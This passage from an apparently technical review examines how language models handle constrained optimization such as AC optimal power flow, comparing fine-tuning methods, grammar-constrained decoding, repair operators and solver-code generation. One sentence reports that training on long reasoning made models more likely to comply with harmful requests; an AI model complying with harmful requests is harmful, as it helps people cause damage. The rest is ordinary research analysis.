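| Cards in a new color, images | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation in new cities, images | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

Further supervised fine-tuning made the model worse in every test, and reinforcement learning improved it. But the title's claim is stronger than the experiments support. Reinforcement learning failed completely without an initial supervised stage, because the base model's answers were too disorganized to score. It also could not restore a model's performance after too much supervised fine-tuning. In the text card game, the benefit depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from a checker. Success on the new card values rose by 5.99 percentage points with up to ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 points with one round.

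In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the failure and looked for its cause, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained models with the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", then tested them on prompts that replaced these words with numbers or letters. Success on the altered prompts rose briefly during training and then usually fell almost to zero.

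The researchers then gave the models the new instructions but scored the answers by the old ones. In Sokoban, the models succeeded about as often as they did on familiar problems. They could still solve the puzzles, but they had learned to ignore instructions that never changed during training. When each training example used randomly chosen words for the moves, the models learned to follow new instructions.

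Varied prompts alone were not enough for harder puzzles with larger boards or more boxes, so Lin and colleagues also added written reasoning to the training answers. On these puzzles, the combination matched or beat their reinforcement-learning baselines, which weakens the case that the supervised loss is the problem. But the reasoning came from a model they had first trained with reinforcement learning, and they kept only its correct solutions, so supervised fine-tuning did well partly by copying what reinforcement learning had found.

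Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, measured whether training on mathematics improved performance in other subjects. Qwen3 14B scored 44.1% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, before fine-tuning. After eight passes through 20,000 mathematics problems with long, verified reasoning, it scored 63.3%. When trained on the same final explanations without the long reasoning, it scored only 48.3%.

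With the number of updates fixed at 640, one pass through 20,000 examples gave a GPQA score of 46.8%, while eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9%. Scores in other subjects often fell early in training and recovered later, so researchers who stopped early could have concluded that the training did not transfer. Weaker models gained little or got worse, and training on long reasoning also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. The main experiments compare supervised runs only with one another and with the untuned models, so they show that this training can transfer but not whether it matches reinforcement learning.

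Other researchers have changed the loss or the choice of examples. Lin and colleagues describe work by Wu et al. and by Qin and Springenberg that gives training examples different weights, and a method by Zhu et al. that limits how far each update can move the model. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the training data for models that process both images and text.

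None of these experiments tested physical feasibility, but they suggest a problem with the grid training. Because the intact grids differ only in their loads, a model could learn to ignore the lines, as the Sokoban models ignored the names of the moves. That would help explain the larger errors in the N-1 scenarios. A similar test would compare the model's N-1 answers with the solver's answers for the intact grid under the same loads. If the model's answers were closer to those than to the solver's N-1 answers, the model was probably ignoring the missing line. Training on many different grid layouts might then help, although ignoring the lines would not explain why the models also fail to balance intact grids.

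Training on written reasoning would be harder to arrange. Lin and colleagues' method keeps only reasoning that leads to a correct answer, and the grid models produced few if any fully feasible answers. A program could instead write out a conventional solver's iterations as training text, but this would work only if the model could do the arithmetic.

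## Enforcing feasibility outside the model

Training on the constraints can make feasible answers more likely, but it cannot guarantee them. A separate program can enforce some constraints regardless of what the model has learned. It can block invalid tokens as the model writes, repair the finished answer, or solve the whole problem from the model's description of it.

### Masking tokens that would break the format

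Grammar-constrained decoding controls the format of an answer while the model is writing it. A grammar is a set of rules that defines every permitted text, such as JSON with one voltage and one angle for each bus. At each step, a program works out which tokens the grammar allows next and sets the probability of all others to zero, so the model can choose only an allowed token. After the label for a voltage, for example, the next token must begin a number.

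Every completed output then follows the grammar, even if the model was never trained on the format. The guarantee does not cover an output that reaches the length limit before its last bracket. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) tested decoders on JSON writing with three models, and only the paper's own decoder produced valid output every time with all three.

A grammar can also restrict a single number to a range, so it could enforce the voltage and generator limits stated in a grid problem. With such a grammar, even a model with random weights would give valid responses and get about the same constraint-satisfaction score as the fine-tuned models. But no practical grammar can express power balance, which depends on many numbers at once.

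Masking does little to make the content of an answer correct. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested it on tool calls, in which a model names a function and fills in its arguments. The Llama and Mistral models already wrote valid calls, and masking changed the share of correct ones by 0.0 percentage points.

Forcing a model's output to follow a grammar can even make its answers worse. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) cites a finding by Park et al. that simple masking distorts a model's choices toward valid but worse answers. Because masking blocks tokens one at a time, it may steer the model into text it would rarely have written. In *STAGE* (2026), training a small Qwen model to extract data into JSON raised the accuracy of its values by 22 points, but adding a grammar to the trained model then lowered it by two points.

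### Repairing the finished answer

*Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines masking with repair in a system called FALCON. It handles the same seven routing, graph and scheduling problems that Jiang and colleagues used. A grammar makes the answer readable, and a repair operator, a program written for each type of problem, makes it feasible. For a vertex cover, the operator adds nodes until every edge touches a node in the cover. For orienteering, it removes the stops with the lowest ratio of prize to added distance until the route is short enough.

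A repair operator $\mathcal{R}$ has to meet three conditions:

1. It turns every readable answer $x$ into a feasible one.
2. It leaves feasible answers unchanged.
3. It changes an answer by at most $\alpha\, v(x)$, where $v(x)$ is the size of the violation and $\alpha$ is a constant.

The 100% feasibility guarantee follows from the first condition alone. The third gives a bound on the quality lost in repair. If the objective $f$, such as total distance, changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the answer, then

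$$f(\mathcal{R}(x)) \le f(x) + L\,\alpha\,v(x).$$

Fixing a small violation should therefore make the solution only slightly worse. But this bound can be very loose for orienteering, where fixing a route that is 0.001 too long means dropping at least one stop. The constant $\alpha$ then has to be at least 1,000.

The guarantee also depends on the program meeting the first condition. The published vehicle-routing procedure has no step that takes a customer who appears on two routes off one of them, so as written it could return an infeasible plan.

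FALCON's third part, adaptive sampling, improves quality. The model writes between 8 and 64 answers, and the system keeps the best. Sampling stops early once $(1+m)/(2+n)$ reaches 0.85, where $m$ of the $n$ answers so far match the best one. Eight identical answers give 0.90, so sampling can stop there on an easy problem. This method used 26.7 answers on average and left a 2.23% gap to the reference solutions, compared with 2.18% when the model always wrote 64.

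### An overloaded delivery route

Suppose a depot is at (0, 0) and three customers are at A (0, 3), B (4, 3) and C (4, 0), with distances in kilometers. They need 4, 5 and 3 crates, and a vehicle holds 10. A model sends one vehicle to A, B and C in that order. The route is 3 + 4 + 3 + 4 = 14 km long, but its load of 12 crates exceeds the vehicle's capacity.

FALCON's rule splits an overloaded route by sending the vehicle back to the depot partway and giving the remaining customers to a new vehicle. The first part must be within capacity. Among the splits that meet this condition, the rule picks the one that adds the least distance:

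- Splitting after A adds 3 + 5 − 4 = 4 km.
- Splitting after B adds 5 + 4 − 3 = 6 km.

It therefore splits after A. One vehicle carries 4 crates and the other carries 8, and together they drive 18 km.

Now suppose the model's plan also sent a vehicle with 6 crates to a customer D at (8, 0), a 16 km round trip that passes C. That vehicle had room for C's 3 crates. Moving C to its route would have fixed the overload and cut the whole plan to 28 km, compared with 34 km for the repaired plan. The rule doesn't produce this plan because it never moves a customer between existing routes.

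### How much credit the model deserves

Every FALCON answer in the tests was feasible, but the repair operator would guarantee that for any model. The only evidence of the model's own ability is how good the repaired answers are and how much repair they needed.

The paper includes one useful comparison, using a single answer per problem from a model trained only with SFT.

| Problem | Feasible, SFT only | Feasible, SFT and repair | Average gap, SFT only | Average gap, SFT and repair |
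|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveling salesman | 89% | 100% | 2.30% | 2.18% |
| Vehicle routing | 59% | 100% | 6.02% | 5.72% |

If the feasible vehicle routes kept their average gap, the gap for the repaired ones averaged about 5.3%. The model's overloaded plans were therefore nearly right, which fits the small violations that Jiang and colleagues found. However, the SFT-only figures are identical to those of Jiang and colleagues, so they may come from a different training run.

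Liu and colleagues do not report how well repair works without the model. Given a random or empty answer, the operator for the traveling-salesman problem would still build a whole route by inserting cities one by one. The paper does report results for a simpler rule, always driving to the nearest remaining customer. That rule produced vehicle routes 18% to 22% longer than the reference, compared with 1% to 6% for FALCON with adaptive sampling. The model therefore probably contributes a lot to quality, but the evidence is indirect because the nearest-customer rule differs from the repair operator.

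Repair was not always necessary for feasibility either. When Jiang and colleagues' model wrote eight answers per problem, at least one was feasible for every problem in six of the seven problem types, and for 94% of independent set problems. Generating several answers works only if the model sometimes succeeds. A model with a 59% chance of success per answer needs 1.7 attempts on average to get a feasible one. The fine-tuned grid models' rate on 30 buses was at most 4.2%, so they would need at least 24 attempts on average, and if the true rate is zero, no number would be enough.

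### Correcting a grid answer with a power-flow solver

For a power grid, the closest thing to a repair operator is a power-flow solver. It keeps most generators' predicted active power and voltage magnitude, then uses Newton-Raphson to calculate the other voltages and the reactive power. The generator at the slack bus supplies any missing active power.

*Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* tested this correction on predictions by HH-MPNN, the graph network described earlier, for a 118-bus grid. The largest active-power mismatch fell to about 0.00001 per unit (0.001 MW on a 100 MVA base), and line overloads shrank. The network's last layer had kept every generator within its limits, but after the correction some exceeded them by up to 1.06 per unit of active power (106 MW) and 3.97 per unit of reactive power (397 megavars).

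The limits can break because a generator has to supply the missing power. In the copperplate example, the answer of 59 and 39.5 MW was 1.5 MW short. If generator A makes up the difference, it has to produce 60.5 MW, above its limit of 60. Generator B could have supplied it easily. A solver can instead hold a generator at its reactive limit, but the voltage there then has to change and may leave its permitted range.

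In the paper's test, the average reactive power mismatch rose from about 0.006 to 0.059 per unit, although an AC power-flow solver should balance reactive power too. The paper does not explain the increase, so the test clearly shows restored balance only for active power.

The correction took 466 milliseconds per problem. The same paper lists 421 milliseconds for solving the full optimization problem from scratch with Ipopt. The Ipopt time comes from another study, probably on different hardware, but it suggests that correcting a fast prediction can use up all the time the prediction saved.

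This correction would also sharply raise the language models' constraint scores without making the models any better at physics. Suppose the solver found a solution for a 14-bus answer with every voltage in range and only the slack generator over its active-power limit. The answer would pass 32 of 33 checks, or 97%, even if several generators exceeded their reactive-power limits, which the score ignores.

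### Why AC power flow has no cheap general repair

The routing and graph problems are easier to repair because each has an obvious feasible fallback. A planner can give every delivery customer a separate vehicle, and the set of all nodes is always a vertex cover. A power grid has no such fallback because generating too much power violates the balance constraint just as generating too little does.

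Finding even one feasible answer can be hard. *AC-Feasibility on Tree Networks is NP-Hard* (2014) proves that deciding whether some combination of generator outputs can meet a given demand is NP-hard, even on grids without loops. This means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. *Strong NP-hardness of AC power flows feasibility* (2015) strengthens this result by showing that the difficulty does not come only from very large numbers in the problem.

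A fast, general repair operator would contradict this expectation, because anyone could give it an arbitrary answer and determine whether the demand could be met by checking whether the result was feasible. This argument concerns only the worst case, however. Ipopt solved the problems in OPFData, and an operator that worked only on ordinary grids could still be useful.

Grid operators routinely adjust infeasible solutions. Many plan with the linear DC approximation, whose solutions always violate the full AC equations. *Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility for Approximate Optimal Power Flow* (Johnson and Shin, 2026) proposes a way to calculate the lowest cost of making an approximate solution feasible. That cost could be a better measure for language models than a pass rate, because it would distinguish an answer that needs a slight adjustment from one that is useless.

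### Letting the model write the problem

A language model can instead translate a request into code and leave the calculation to a solver. *ProOPF* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 121 expert-written optimal power flow (OPF) tasks. The model changes a standard OPF program, and its code counts as correct if the solver returns the same optimal cost as the expert's code.

The table gives success rates with solved examples in the prompt. The untuned models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

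| Task | Best of six untuned models | Qwen3 30B, untuned | Qwen3 30B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change stated numbers, such as a 10% higher load | 94.4% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Infer the changes from a situation, such as a heatwave | 6.7% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Change stated numbers and add new constraints or goals | 37.9% | 0% | 20.7% |
| Infer the changes and add new constraints or goals | 0% | 0% | 11.5% |

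Supervised fine-tuning on 12,000 examples improved results on every type of task. A detailed prompt with reference code and guidance on interpreting situations also helped, raising GPT-5.2's success rate on the hardest tasks from zero to 26.9% (7 of 26), though the exact rate is uncertain with so few tasks.

Much of the benefit of this approach comes from starting with a trusted program that already contains the power-balance equations, so the model does not have to write or solve them.

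*OPT-Engine* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of having DeepSeek-V3.2 solve the same problems: reasoning in text alone, using Python for calculations but no optimization solver, and writing code for a solver. The table shows the hardest settings tested. An answer is correct if its objective is within 0.1% of the optimum.

| Problem | Measure | Text only | Python, no solver | Solver code |
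|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveling salesman | Feasible | 64% | 52% | 88% |
| Traveling salesman | Correct | 2% | 44% | 80% |
| Knapsack | Feasible | 61.8% | 87.1% | 100% |
| Knapsack | Correct | 45.6% | 78.6% | 95.7% |
| Network flow | Feasible | 0% | 75% | 100% |
| Network flow | Correct | 0% | 75% | 100% |

Of the three problems, network flow is the most relevant to power grids because flow has to balance at every node, although its equations are linear. Access to Python alone raised the model's share of feasible network-flow answers from zero to 75%, but it slightly reduced the share of feasible traveling-salesman routes. The solver was still better on all three problems.

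Solver code requires a model that can program. The small model Qwen3 4B wrote runnable code for only 23.1% of knapsack problems, and it did better on small problems with text alone. Reinforcement learning raised that share to 99.6%.

### Code that runs but solves the wrong problem

A solver guarantees at most that its answer satisfies the constraints in the code. Code can therefore run but describe the wrong problem, much as a well-formatted output can be infeasible. *SemOPT* (2026) calls this mismatch between the code and the problem a semantic error.

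In the copperplate example, code that omits generator A's 60 MW limit would have A produce all 100 MW. The solver would report an optimal cost of €2,000, but the plan would overload A. Code that wrongly sets the limit at 50 MW would give a feasible plan in which each generator produces 50 MW, costing €2,500 instead of €2,400. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) makes the same distinction in general: an optimization model with constraints that are too loose can produce infeasible answers, while one with constraints that are too tight produces poor answers or none.

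Chen and colleagues found that adding a simple constraint, such as requiring exactly one of two items to go into the knapsack, lowered accuracy on all the problem types they show. Sometimes this was because the model left the new constraint out of its code. Rewording the problem or adding a constant to the objective made little difference.

The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) reports a test in which solvers found feasible solutions for 91.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs, but only 0.5% of the programs described the problem correctly. Stronger models also misdescribe problems. In *FrontierOR*, misspecified constraints accounted for 39.1% of Claude Opus 4.6's errors. For the newer Claude Fable 5, programming defects were the largest category of errors, at 32.0%.

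Solver error messages cannot reveal a missing constraint if the code runs normally. One method in the survey, ReLoop, changes a limit and checks whether the optimal cost changes. If A's limit drops from 60 to 50 MW, the cost should rise by €100. If the cost stays at €2,000, the limit is probably missing. The change has to be large enough to affect the cost in correct code, which lowering B's limit from 80 to 70 MW would not do. ReLoop raised Claude Opus's share of correct programs from 22.6% to 31.1%.

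ProOPF's scoring has a similar weakness. On a grid where no line is near its limit, code that omits the line limits returns the correct cost and passes. The omission would matter only if someone reused the code on a more heavily loaded grid.

### The argument about tools

If solvers do the calculation so well, testing a language model without one may reveal little about its reasoning, an objection Bernier and colleagues raise themselves. A model could understand the grid, choose the right constraints and write correct solver code, yet fail their test because it cannot do the arithmetic.

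One argument for using language models to predict optimal power flow (OPF) solutions without a solver is that other neural networks do so reliably, and that an earlier study, *PowerGraph-LLM*, suggested language models could too on small grids. The networks show that a model can learn the task, but they receive the grid in an easier form, and *PowerGraph-LLM* never checked power balance.

Their second answer is that the models also failed at valid output and basic constraints, which require less calculation. This is true of valid output on the 118-bus grid. But on the smaller grids, the models mostly wrote valid answers within the limits and failed at power balance, which requires the most calculation. This is what we would expect if the objection were right.

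The results still matter to anyone who wants a model to produce grid settings directly, since the model would have to calculate them. To separate reasoning from arithmetic, researchers could repeat Chen and colleagues' comparison on the grid problems, giving the same models no tools, Python alone or a solver. ProOPF suggests that the models would do well with a solver. The intact-grid problems list every load explicitly, much like ProOPF's easiest tasks, where two models wrote correct code for 34 of 36. The grid data are already in a structured file, so a short script could pass them to a solver without a language model.
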